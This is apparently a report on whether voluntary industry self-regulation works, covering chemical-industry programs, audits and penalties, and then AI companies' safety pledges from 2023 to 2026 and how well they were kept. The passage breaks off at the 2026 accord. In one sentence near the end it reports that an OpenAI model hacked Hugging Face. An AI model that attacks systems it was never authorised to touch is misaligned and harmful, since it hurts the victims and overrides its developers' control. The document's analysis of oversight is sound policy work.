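| | Participants, 1989–91 | Participants, 1992–95 | Non-participants, 1989–91 | Non-participants, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 32.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

After adjusting for differences in plants' earlier toxic releases and violation records, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had lowered a plant's chance of an inspection by 26% and its chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Participants also polluted less after joining, which Innes and Sam think reduced inspections by roughly another 6%.

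The results have some weak points. The average number of inspections per plant, as opposed to the share of plants with at least one, rose by the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam suggest that officials were paying more attention to large firms in those years, and that participants would have had even more inspections outside the program. Some of the apparent relief could also be a return to normal, because if firms joined after an unusually bad couple of years with inspectors, the next few years would probably have been easier anyway. Innes and Sam found no sign of hidden differences between firms that might explain both joining and later inspections, but such tests can miss them.

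A fall in inspections can be reasonable, because an agency with few inspectors should send them to the plants most likely to break the law. Researchers can account for some of this targeting by adjusting for past releases and violations, but officials may know more than researchers do. For example, an inspector might reasonably skip a plant whose manager had just filed a detailed plan for cutting emissions.

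Innes and Sam interpret their results as an unspoken bargain, in which officials were more lenient with participants because they cut pollution. They estimate that joining 33/50 reduced firms' releases of the 17 chemicals by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Most of the reduction came in 1992, before inspections became less frequent. But other researchers found that the program had no effect on releases, and if they are right, some firms were treated leniently for cuts they would have made anyway. The EPA later made such bargains openly through its Performance Track program, which offered participants less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

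### Workplace inspections of Responsible Care members

The EPA ran 33/50, so it had a stake in the program. Responsible Care was the industry's own program, so government inspectors had less reason to reward its members. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) used inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, to study whether inspectors rewarded members anyway.

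An event at a plant, such as an accident or a complaint, triggers most kinds of OSHA inspection. A safer plant would have fewer of these even if inspectors ignored membership. Li and Khanna therefore used planned inspections as their main test, since these are the only kind that a plant's current performance does not trigger. Members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and those inspections may also have been more lenient. Although members' overall chance of an inspection was no lower, Li and Khanna conclude that members received significantly less attention from regulators, because planned inspections are more stringent than the other kinds.

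There may be another explanation. An earlier version of the study, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2016), measured how likely an inspection was to be planned, given that a plant was inspected at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OSHA visits 10 of every 100 plants in both groups, and that six of the visits to non-members are planned, compared with four of the visits to members. Members then have fewer planned visits, but they also have six visits prompted by an accident or complaint, while non-members have four. OSHA might have cut back on planned visits to members because it trusted them, or because it had recently been to their plants for other reasons.

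If the relief was real, it is hard to see how members earned it through better safety, since there is little reliable evidence that membership reduced accidents. Of the evidence on regulators, this comes closest to showing that membership gave firms protection they didn't deserve.

### Investors' reactions to accidents

Share prices give a rough measure of how much trouble investors expect a firm to have with customers, regulators and the public. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and how they affected the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations. They first estimated how each firm's shares usually moved with the stock market, and then calculated

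abnormal return = actual return − expected return

for the five days after each accident. If a firm's shares would normally have risen by 1% but fell by 0.5%, the abnormal return was −1.5%.

Before Bhopal, a typical accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, roughly what firms lost on average from their own accidents over the whole period. After the program began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

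The timing alone is weak evidence, because companies also had to start disclosing their toxic emissions in the late 1980s, and safety laws became stricter. But Barnett and King checked whether investors were forgetting about Bhopal, and found that the number of days since the disaster did not explain the change.

Comparing members' accidents with non-members' is more informative. Before the program, an accident at a member of the association cost other firms 0.81 percentage points more than a similar accident at a non-member. After the program began, the difference shifted by 1.08 points in members' favour, so a member's accident cost other firms 0.27 points less than a non-member's. Investors seem to have become less worried about what a member's accident meant for the rest of the industry.

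Barnett and King attribute this, tentatively, to better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association improved its emergency-response centre, which connected emergency crews with experts on the chemicals involved. These efforts could reassure people even if members were no safer than before. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any firm communicated, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

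When another firm had an accident, members' shares fell about as much as non-members' shares did. Barnett and King's main analysis leaves out the firm that had the accident, so it can't show whether investors were more forgiving of a careless member. It does show that a member's accident did less damage to its competitors. This could even weaken peer pressure, since executives have less reason to press a badly run company to improve if its accidents do less harm to their own companies.

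Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, also found that much of the benefit was shared. Using ten years of data on the chemical industry, he examined whether firms stay in such programs for benefits that only members get or to sustain a program that helps the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second explanation. There are also some signs of a private benefit, since members' share prices became less volatile after the program began and non-members' did not.

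A program can shield firms from scrutiny even if the benefit is shared by the whole industry. If it makes the public less worried about chemical plants in general, every firm faces less pressure, including dirty ones that never joined. Comparing members with non-members would not reveal this. But one would then expect non-members to slacken too, whereas King and Lenox found that non-members' emissions fell faster after 1990 than before.

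The share-price results are also less precise than the sample size suggests. Barnett and King had 30,751 observations, but these came from only 92 accidents, and different firms' reactions to the same accident are not independent. Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, and about 17% from the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care.

### How voluntary cuts can prevent a law

A program might also protect firms by making new laws less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a game in three stages. First, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If the public campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. Firms will cut pollution voluntarily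 if they can cut just enough that the public doesn't find a campaign worthwhile, and if this is cheaper for them than the law would be.

Suppose, for example, that a campaign would lead to a law that cuts pollution by 10 units, each worth 1 to the public, and that campaigning costs the public 6. If the industry has done nothing, the public gains 10 − 6 = 4 from a campaign, so it campaigns.

It might seem that the industry could prevent this by cutting 4 units. But in the case that Maxwell and colleagues concentrate on, voluntary cuts only partly replace the cuts that a law would require. Suppose that each unit of voluntary cuts reduces the law's demands by 0.8 units. If the industry voluntarily cuts v units, a campaign would bring the total to

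v + (10 − 0.8v) = 10 + 0.2v

The public will not bother to campaign if it does at least as well without one:

v ≥ 10 + 0.2v − 6

So v must be at least 5. The industry cuts 5 units instead of 10, and the public gains 5 instead of 4. Both are better off because nobody pays for a political fight. The next table shows the results for other campaign costs.

| Cost of a campaign to the public | Voluntary cut needed to prevent it | What the industry does | Public's net gain |
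|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | Nothing, because there is no threat | 0 |
| 9 | 1.25 | Cuts 1.25 voluntarily | 1.25 |
| 6 | 5 | Cuts 5 voluntarily | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | Cuts 10 voluntarily and saves the cost of lobbying | 10 |
| 1 | 11.25 | Accepts a law that requires 10 | 9 |

The last two rows show that if campaigning becomes too easy, voluntary cuts big enough to prevent a law cost firms more than the law itself, so firms stop trying to prevent it. The public then has to pay for a campaign and can end up slightly worse off. Maxwell and colleagues therefore question whether governments should subsidise consumer groups' lobbying.

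In the model, the public gains on balance from voluntary action, but in the main example pollution falls by only half as much as it would under the law. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying already produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that voluntary action may cut pollution even less.

The public can also lose if the program makes campaigning harder. Suppose an association uses its program to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, raising the cost of a successful campaign from 6 to 9. The industry then has to cut only 1.25 units, and the public gets 1.25 instead of the 4 it would have gained from campaigning. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that consumers could be worse off if voluntary action weakened their threat to campaign.

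The model also assumes that the public can see the voluntary cuts and that firms can't reverse them, for instance because the cuts are built into their production technology. Responsible Care asked for good-faith efforts, which a firm could quietly abandon, and the same would be true of many AI companies' pledges. If an industry promises 5 units and delivers 2, a public that trusted the promise gets 2 instead of 4.

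The model assumes that all firms are identical, so it cannot show whether laggards benefit more than leaders. In practice, a law might have forced a dirty firm to make expensive changes that a cleaner competitor had already made. The dirty firm would then gain most if the voluntary effort prevented the law, even if it contributed nothing to that effort.

### Whether the chemical industry avoided new laws

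The industry was fairly open about wanting to avoid regulation. According to Lenox, the association gave this as one of its reasons for creating Responsible Care. It argued in 1991 that companies could reduce pollution more cheaply by regulating themselves than by following government rules. Partridge, in *Corporate Self-Regulation*, recalls that industry leaders of the time said, "if we don't clean up our act, then the government will." These remarks fit the model, but they don't show bad faith, since a company may really clean up even if it does so because it fears a law.

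Partridge, an environmental philosopher, sat on the program's Public Advisory Panel from 1994 to 2001 and is more suspicious of the association's later behaviour. The panel regularly raised concerns about the association's lobbying. In the autumn of 2000, the association told panel members that it was reconsidering the panel's future and would call them in mid-November. It called in December, a couple of days after the Supreme Court settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush, and ended the panel. Partridge speculates that the association no longer needed the panel once it expected a friendlier government. The timing is suggestive, but it is the only evidence for this, and the association did set up a replacement body. Partridge was also impressed by many of the plants and managers the panel visited.

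Firms seem to respond to the threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues report that releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, before there were specific limits on them. Releases were lower in states where conservation groups had more members and so could more easily campaign for a law. Innes and Sam similarly found that firms in states with more Sierra Club members were more likely to join the 33/50 program and released less. These results show that firms acted when a law seemed likely, but not that their efforts stopped a law from passing.

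Regulation of the chemical industry kept expanding, and by 2002 the law covered most of what Responsible Care had originally asked for. LaPlante reports that in 1994 the EPA increased the number of chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory from about 300 to 600. The association challenged 152 of the additions in court. In 1997 the government extended the reporting rules to seven more industries.

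The industry resisted some other proposals more successfully. By early 1998, Congress had not passed a law making companies report the toxic chemicals they used as well as those they released. It is hard to tell whether Responsible Care contributed to this, because the association also lobbied directly against such rules, and according to LaPlante, the political action committees of its member companies had given $31 million to congressional candidates since 1989. Those donations may have mattered more than the program's reputation.

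Individual firms could also cite the program when someone asked them to do more. Maxwell and colleagues repeat a 1990 charge that Union Carbide had used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. If true, this is a clear case of a company using membership to resist outside demands, but the evidence is one second-hand report, with no information on whether the people asking gave up.

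### When a promise attracts critics

Joining a program can also bring a firm more scrutiny, because critics can hold it to its promises. The association's invitation to track its members led the U.S. Public Interest Research Group to telephone some of the members' most polluting plants in 1992 and again for its 1998 report. The group did not call non-members.

Critics also affected the program itself. Barnett and King write that its leadership changed partly because of articles suggesting that members had not reduced their pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some members. King says in the Tuck School of Business article that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the program.

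Bad publicity about a program harms all its members. The article by King and Lenox compared averages, so a company that had ignored the codes suffered no more from the publicity than one that had followed them. Such scrutiny gives a lagging firm a strong reason to improve only if the association responds by checking on individual firms.

There is no sign that joining brought more attention from regulators. Innes and Sam found almost no change in inspections in 1992, the first full year after firms began to join 33/50, and a fall after that. Li and Khanna found no reduction in Responsible Care members' overall chance of an inspection, and they did not report an increase.

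### Whether the worst performers gain protection and do less

The fall in pressure is the best supported of the three steps in the shield effect, at least for pressure from regulators. Two studies of different programs and different inspectors both found some reduction in pressure on members. The evidence that outsiders give members credit is more indirect, because it comes mainly from how inspectors and investors behaved. There is little sign that the public paid attention.

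No study here shows that laggards in particular got this protection. Innes and Sam estimated one effect for all participants, clean or dirty. They also found that plants with more past violations faced more enforcement actions, and that plants that had faced enforcement actions had more inspections afterwards. A participant with a bad record may therefore have lost much of what it gained by joining. Li and Khanna reported an average for Responsible Care members, and Barnett and King did not separate well-run members from badly run ones. Lenox argues that some firms joined Responsible Care to mask poor performance, but his only evidence is that dirtier firms tended to join.

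The evidence for the last step is weaker still. Innes and Sam's study is the only one of these that measured both the pressure on firms and how they then behaved, and it found no evidence that they slackened. Participants' releases dropped in 1992 and stayed down over the next three years, even though inspections became less frequent. Firms that had recently had fewer inspections did not release significantly more. This is only moderately reassuring, because inspectors had few legal limits on the 17 chemicals to enforce at the time. A firm that expected fewer visits might have relaxed its controls on other pollutants instead.

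The little evidence on laggards in Responsible Care goes against the idea that membership protects them from scrutiny. In the draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution study, membership had a better effect on dirtier plants.

A direct test would compare the dirtiest members with equally dirty non-members. Researchers would check whether inspections fell at the members' plants after the firms joined, and then whether emissions at those plants fell more slowly than at the non-members' plants. The EPA has collected inspection records and emissions reports for individual plants since the late 1980s, so researchers could carry out at least a rough version of this test for firms that joined after the program began.

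## What outside audits and penalties change

Until 2005, members of Responsible Care graded themselves, so outsiders who gave them credit for belonging had little evidence to base it on. The association then began requiring every member to hire an outside auditor. This let researchers compare the same plants' accidents and emissions before and after the change.

### The 2005 reform

In the 1990s, members could ask people from other companies to review how they managed safety and the environment. More than 60% did, according to Debra Phillips, the association's managing director for Responsible Care, in the magazine Quality Digest in 2006. Vidovic and colleagues point out that the reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions.

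By 2002, Phillips writes, performance had levelled off in some areas, the law had come to require most of what the program did, and few outsiders recognised or supported the program. Some members still argued against certification. They feared it would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and pointed out that nobody had clearly shown formal management systems improve performance. The industry was also in a downturn, and no company wanted another audit. But most members expected certification to help, and the board approved it.

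Under the new rules, an accredited auditing firm examines a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audit and must renew the certificate every three years. They can choose between the association's own standard, called the Responsible Care Management System, and RC14001, which is ISO 14001 plus 27 requirements on matters such as transport risks and security. Members also have to report performance data, which the association publishes company by company.

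### What members have to do today

Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019), a senior executive of each member company must sign the guiding principles. The company must also follow codes on security, product safety and process safety, report its performance data every year, and pass an outside audit. The council's website gives much the same list. In February 2026, Canada's chemical association agreed to make the American certification model the only route to certification for its members, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026).

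To pass an audit, a company must identify its hazards, rank the risks, set targets with deadlines, train its staff, and investigate accidents and correct their causes. But the company chooses its targets, what to measure, and how often to check that it is obeying environmental and safety laws. A plant with high emissions can therefore pass if it has a proper system for managing them. The standard does require senior managers to review whether the company met its targets, so an auditor could object to a plan that everyone had ignored.

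The 2019 standard has no rule about expulsion, although the association had earlier reserved the right to expel companies that persistently ignored the program. Vidovic and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the association had never expelled a member for noncompliance, and it does not appear to have announced an expulsion since. Some companies may have left quietly to avoid an audit.

In 2012, 21 state legislators asked the association to expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the main makers of brominated flame retardants. They cited a Chicago Tribune investigation and accused the companies of using deceptive tactics to defeat state bills. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* (2012), the association replied that Responsible Care was "primarily an industry performance measurement and reporting initiative".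 The dispute was about lobbying, so it does not show how the association would treat a company with dangerous plants. But the association's description of the program falls well short of the ethical commitment that members sign.

Three years later, the Center for Effective Government (2015), an advocacy group, asked the association whether directors had to leave its board if their companies repeatedly violated the program's principles. Even people who followed the industry closely apparently did not know the penalties.

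### Accidents before and after certification

Both studies of the reform use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed. The next table illustrates the method with the raw counts of serious accidents from the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues.

| | Accidents per year, 1995–2004 | Accidents per year, 2005–2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 3.2 | 3.8 | +0.6 |
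| Non-members' plants | 5.9 | 6.0 | +0.1 |

Members had 0.6 more accidents a year after the reform, but laws, technology and the economy also changed over that period. Non-members experienced the same changes without having to get certified, so their increase of 0.1 is an estimate of how much members' accidents would have risen anyway. The remaining 0.5, or one extra accident every two years, is the estimated effect of certification. This estimate is right only if accidents in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

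With so few accidents, a single bad year could produce a difference of that size. The draft's main model adjusts for government inspections, fines and permanent differences between plants. It estimates that certification led to 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members averaged 0.81, so the study can't rule out that certification halved their accidents or increased them by three-quarters.

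The published version (2018) covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li and colleagues again found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. This version has about half as many observations as the draft, so its estimates are unlikely to be much more precise.

The results are too imprecise to establish that certification made no difference. The draft suggests that it made none because companies already had good reasons of their own to prevent accidents, which may be true.

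The association's own figures also leave unclear whether certification improves safety. The association reports on its website that Responsible Care companies have a worker safety rate five times better than that of US manufacturing and three times better than that of the chemical business overall. But members tend to be large companies, which may have been safer to begin with, and the figures do not compare their record before and after certification.

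### Emissions before and after certification

In their published study of emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, Vidovic and colleagues (2019) found no statistically discernible average effect of certification in any of several versions of the analysis. Their 2013 draft, which covered 935 plants, gives a better idea of how large an effect they could have missed. It estimates that certification raised a typical plant's toxic air emissions by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% reduction to a 26% increase. A large reduction is therefore unlikely, but a reduction of around 10% is still possible.

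The draft's results were more favourable in pounds than in percentages. Certification lowered emissions by about 27,600 pounds per plant, or roughly 15% of members' average plant emissions before the reform. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The biggest polluters dominate any calculation in pounds, so perhaps some of them made cuts while most plants did not.

Timing also matters. The table below, calculated from the draft's estimates, compares members' emissions each year with what they would have been if they had changed at the same rate as non-members'.

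| Year | Difference in members' emissions |
|---|---|
| 2005 | +10% |
| 2006 | +22% |
| 2007 | +24% |
| 2008 | +2% |
| 2009 | −10% |
| 2010 | −12% |

Vidovic and colleagues suggest that the benefits may have grown over time. This is plausible, because the study treats every member's plant as certified from 2005, when most had not yet had an audit. When Phillips wrote in 2006, auditors had certified only about 100 plants, and the association expected to reach about 300 by the end of 2007. The recession could also explain the later fall. Members' plants were larger and made different products, so their output may have dropped more, and the model has no direct measure of output.

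Some problems with the data could hide a real benefit. The association announced the reform in 2002, and companies that prepared early may have cut their emissions before 2005, which would make the later change look smaller. Li and colleagues also had no membership records for 2002 to 2004, which they say the association refused to provide despite repeated phone calls and emails.

Neither study could show whether the reform changed which companies belonged to the program. Both excluded plants that moved between member and non-member owners, and the accident study also dropped companies that left the program between 2001 and 2005. If badly run companies quit to avoid the auditors, membership would have become a better sign of a company's safety, even if no remaining member improved.

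The draft's attempt to correct for self-selection with instrumental variables is of little use. One version implies that certification cut emissions by 7 million pounds per plant in 2005, more than 40 times what the average member's plant released in a year.

The studies provide no good evidence that certification helped. They are evidence against a large fall in emissions at most plants, but they provide much less information about accidents.

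### Why certification might achieve little

ISO 14001 has a better record, although its auditors also check management systems rather than emissions. Its record may be better partly because firms that volunteer for it are already planning improvements, whereas Responsible Care's members had to get certified whether or not they wanted to change anything. Many audits may also have only confirmed that companies had procedures the law already required.

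The consequences of failing an audit also seem mild. Under the standard, a company is supposed to correct whatever falls short, and it could in principle lose its membership if it refuses. But under the earlier incentive condition, a higher chance of detection has little effect if the penalty is close to zero.

The auditors may have reason to be lenient, because the companies choose and pay them. By 2006 the association had approved more than a dozen auditing firms. One auditor, NSF, advertises on its page *RC14001® and RCMS® Certifications* that it will take over existing certificates, so a company that finds its auditor too strict can probably switch. To find out whether Responsible Care's auditors have in fact been lenient, someone would have to repeat a sample of their audits independently.

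### An experiment with independent auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to have an annual audit, in which the auditor visited three times, measured pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. But plants hired and paid their own auditors, and could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

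The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, with a 20% chance of a check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not just from hiring more honest people.

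Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that had polluted most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

This is stronger evidence than any comparison of Responsible Care members with other firms, because chance decided which plants got the new system. It does not show which part of the system mattered most, since the experiment introduced the changes as a package. (Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.)

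Independent auditors might not have had the same effect in Responsible Care as they did in Gujarat. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against legal limits, and the regulator could fine or close a plant that exceeded them. An honest auditor who checks a chemical company's procedures can reveal less, and the company has less reason to worry about the findings.

### Why the nuclear industry's inspections may work

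The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations belongs to the industry it inspects, but it seems to have avoided many of these problems. It inspects and grades plants and puts pressure on their chief executives. The grades can affect what a company pays for insurance. According to King and Lenox, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed study, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

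King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry had several advantages over the chemical industry. It had fewer companies, and government regulation reduced competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute could report a company to the commission, so a company that ignored its peers risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

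The evidence that the institute made plants safer is suggestive at best. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare with. The industry founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which also led the government to tighten its rules, and operators learned from experience in the following years. A case study can show how inspections and peer pressure changed how managers worked, but not how much of the improvement would have happened without them.

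### How competition law limits penalties

Antitrust law limits how strictly a chemical association can enforce safety rules. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If an association's members agreed not to buy from a company with leaking tanks, the company could sue them for organising a boycott, and a court might suspect that they wanted to take its customers. Heavy fines could raise similar suspicions, especially if large members set rules that small competitors could not afford to follow.

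Expulsion is usually safer, but the legal risk grows with the harm that losing membership does to the company. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that businesses needed in order to compete.

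A company can make and sell chemicals without belonging to the association, so competition law probably isn't the main reason for the lack of expulsions. The chemical distributors' association operated under the same law and expelled several members. Responsible Care's managers may have been more worried about losing dues from the companies that left and influence over them.

### Penalties from informed outsiders

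King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders" should impose the penalties. People from outside the industry are more likely to judge fairly, and putting them in charge prevents companies from using the penalties against competitors. They also need to know enough to investigate individual firms. King and Lenox suggested government regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups.

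The 2005 reform put only part of this proposal into practice, so its disappointing results are not a fair test of the whole idea. Members' auditors came from outside, but they examined management systems and had no power to punish anyone.

The Gujarat experiment comes closer and supports the proposal. Its auditors did not depend on the plants for their pay, they measured pollution, and a regulator acted on what they found. But the law required those audits. The nuclear institute, probably the best example from an industry-run program, also had the support of a powerful regulator. The case for informed outsiders is therefore strongest where the government can punish firms, and there is much less evidence that private outsiders are effective on their own.

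Li and colleagues' accident data also suggest that government penalties may work. In their draft, plants that workplace-safety inspectors had fined had fewer accidents the following year. In their model, a fine of about $11,000, the average among plants that received one, is associated with 0.37 fewer accidents per 100 plants, compared with an overall average of 0.69. But the fines may not be the cause. An accident often leads to an inspection and a fine, and because serious accidents are rare, a plant that has just had one will usually have none the next year.

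Journalists and campaigners can embarrass a company, but someone else usually has to impose the penalty. The Chicago Tribune's articles gave the legislators the information they needed to demand an expulsion in 2012, but the association still had to make the decision. King and Lenox also mention the US film industry's ratings board. That comparison is not very encouraging, because neighbours can't check a safety certificate by inspecting the plant the way viewers can check a rating by watching the film.

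Outsiders also need information that companies may prefer to keep private. King and Lenox could do their research because US law required plants to report toxic emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. The association now publishes members' results, but the companies supply the figures themselves.

Giving inspectors the power to punish also has a drawback, because a manager who expects every finding to reach the regulator has a reason to hide problems from the inspector, including problems that other companies could help fix. The nuclear institute seems to have limited this danger by normally sharing its findings only with members and going to the regulator as a last resort. This depends on companies believing that the institute will report them if they refuse to improve.

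## What AI companies have pledged and how much they have done

AI companies have promised outside checks too, most recently in an accord that six of them signed at the White House in September 2026. It was their third major joint pledge in just over three years. None of the three includes a penalty for a company that ignores it.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
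| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report on their abilities and limits | Nobody in particular |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and hold back models that are too dangerous | Anyone who reads the frameworks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company hires |

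### The White House commitments of 2023

Sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, and said the promises would hold until regulations covered much the same issues. The first seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Some of the promises were fairly concrete. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to encourage other people to report flaws, to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and to publish a report on every significant new model. Other promises, such as using AI to help with society's greatest challenges, were so broad that a company could hardly fail to keep them.

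The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included OpenAI's GPT-4. If this means the frontier of July 2023, the promises cover most leading models released since then. If it means the frontier on the day of a model's release, a company that stays slightly behind its rivals never has to test or report on its models under these promises.

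### How the signatories scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from the eight promises, using what the companies had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

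These scores measure disclosure, not safety. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company with no security, while a careless company with a good communications department could score well. Companies have some reason to keep the details of their security from thieves, but they can describe their general approach without revealing much.

Apple's 13% is particularly hard to interpret because the company had signed only five months before the cut-off and was not a leading developer of the kind of model the promises covered. But leaving Apple out would raise the average only to about 55%, so one company's late signing does not explain the low scores.

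The results are also almost two years old. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic published an account of its security that mentioned more than 100 controls, which would probably raise its score if someone repeated the study. The study is still good evidence that many companies signed a public promise and then gave the public little way to tell whether they had kept it.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

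The British and South Korean governments announced the second pledge at a summit in Seoul. This pledge had a wider membership than the first, with companies from Asia, Europe and the Middle East as well as North America. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It also describes how the company will test for these abilities and which protections the company will add if it finds them. The companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them.

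This promise was much more precise than most of those from 2023, because it had a date and a product that anyone could look for. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025). They include the largest American developers, but eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Not all of the eight had much to write about. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

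Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of what the frameworks lacked was already in at least one competitor's framework.

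Nearly all of the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a clear statement of which abilities would make the company pause development, and a systematic way to look for dangers that nobody had thought of. A numerical limit may be too much to ask. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from long experience with pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. However, a company doesn't need such an estimate to say what test result would make it stop.

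The grades are for written frameworks and don't show whether companies follow them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on AI, tries to assess conduct as well. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, outside experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or slightly worse. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems far more capable than people.

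These grades depend on the experts' judgement and on how much each company chose to reveal, and the institute has strong views on what companies should do. But the grades are broadly consistent with the other two studies. In all three, the best-known American developers tend to do better than the rest, and no company does well on everything.

### Whether the frameworks change what companies do

Some companies have acted on their safety frameworks when it was inconvenient. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. As a precaution, it applied the stricter protections that its policy reserved for models with that ability. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

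Companies also sometimes hold models back. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

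Such cases show that the leading developers do more than write documents, but not how often a company has found a reason to go ahead, because the company runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and makes the decision. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

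### The White House accord of 2026

The third pledge has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because President Trump prefers the term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

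The industry largely wrote the accord itself. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, and a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support.

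Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a close account of the text, which describes four "layers of controls and audits":

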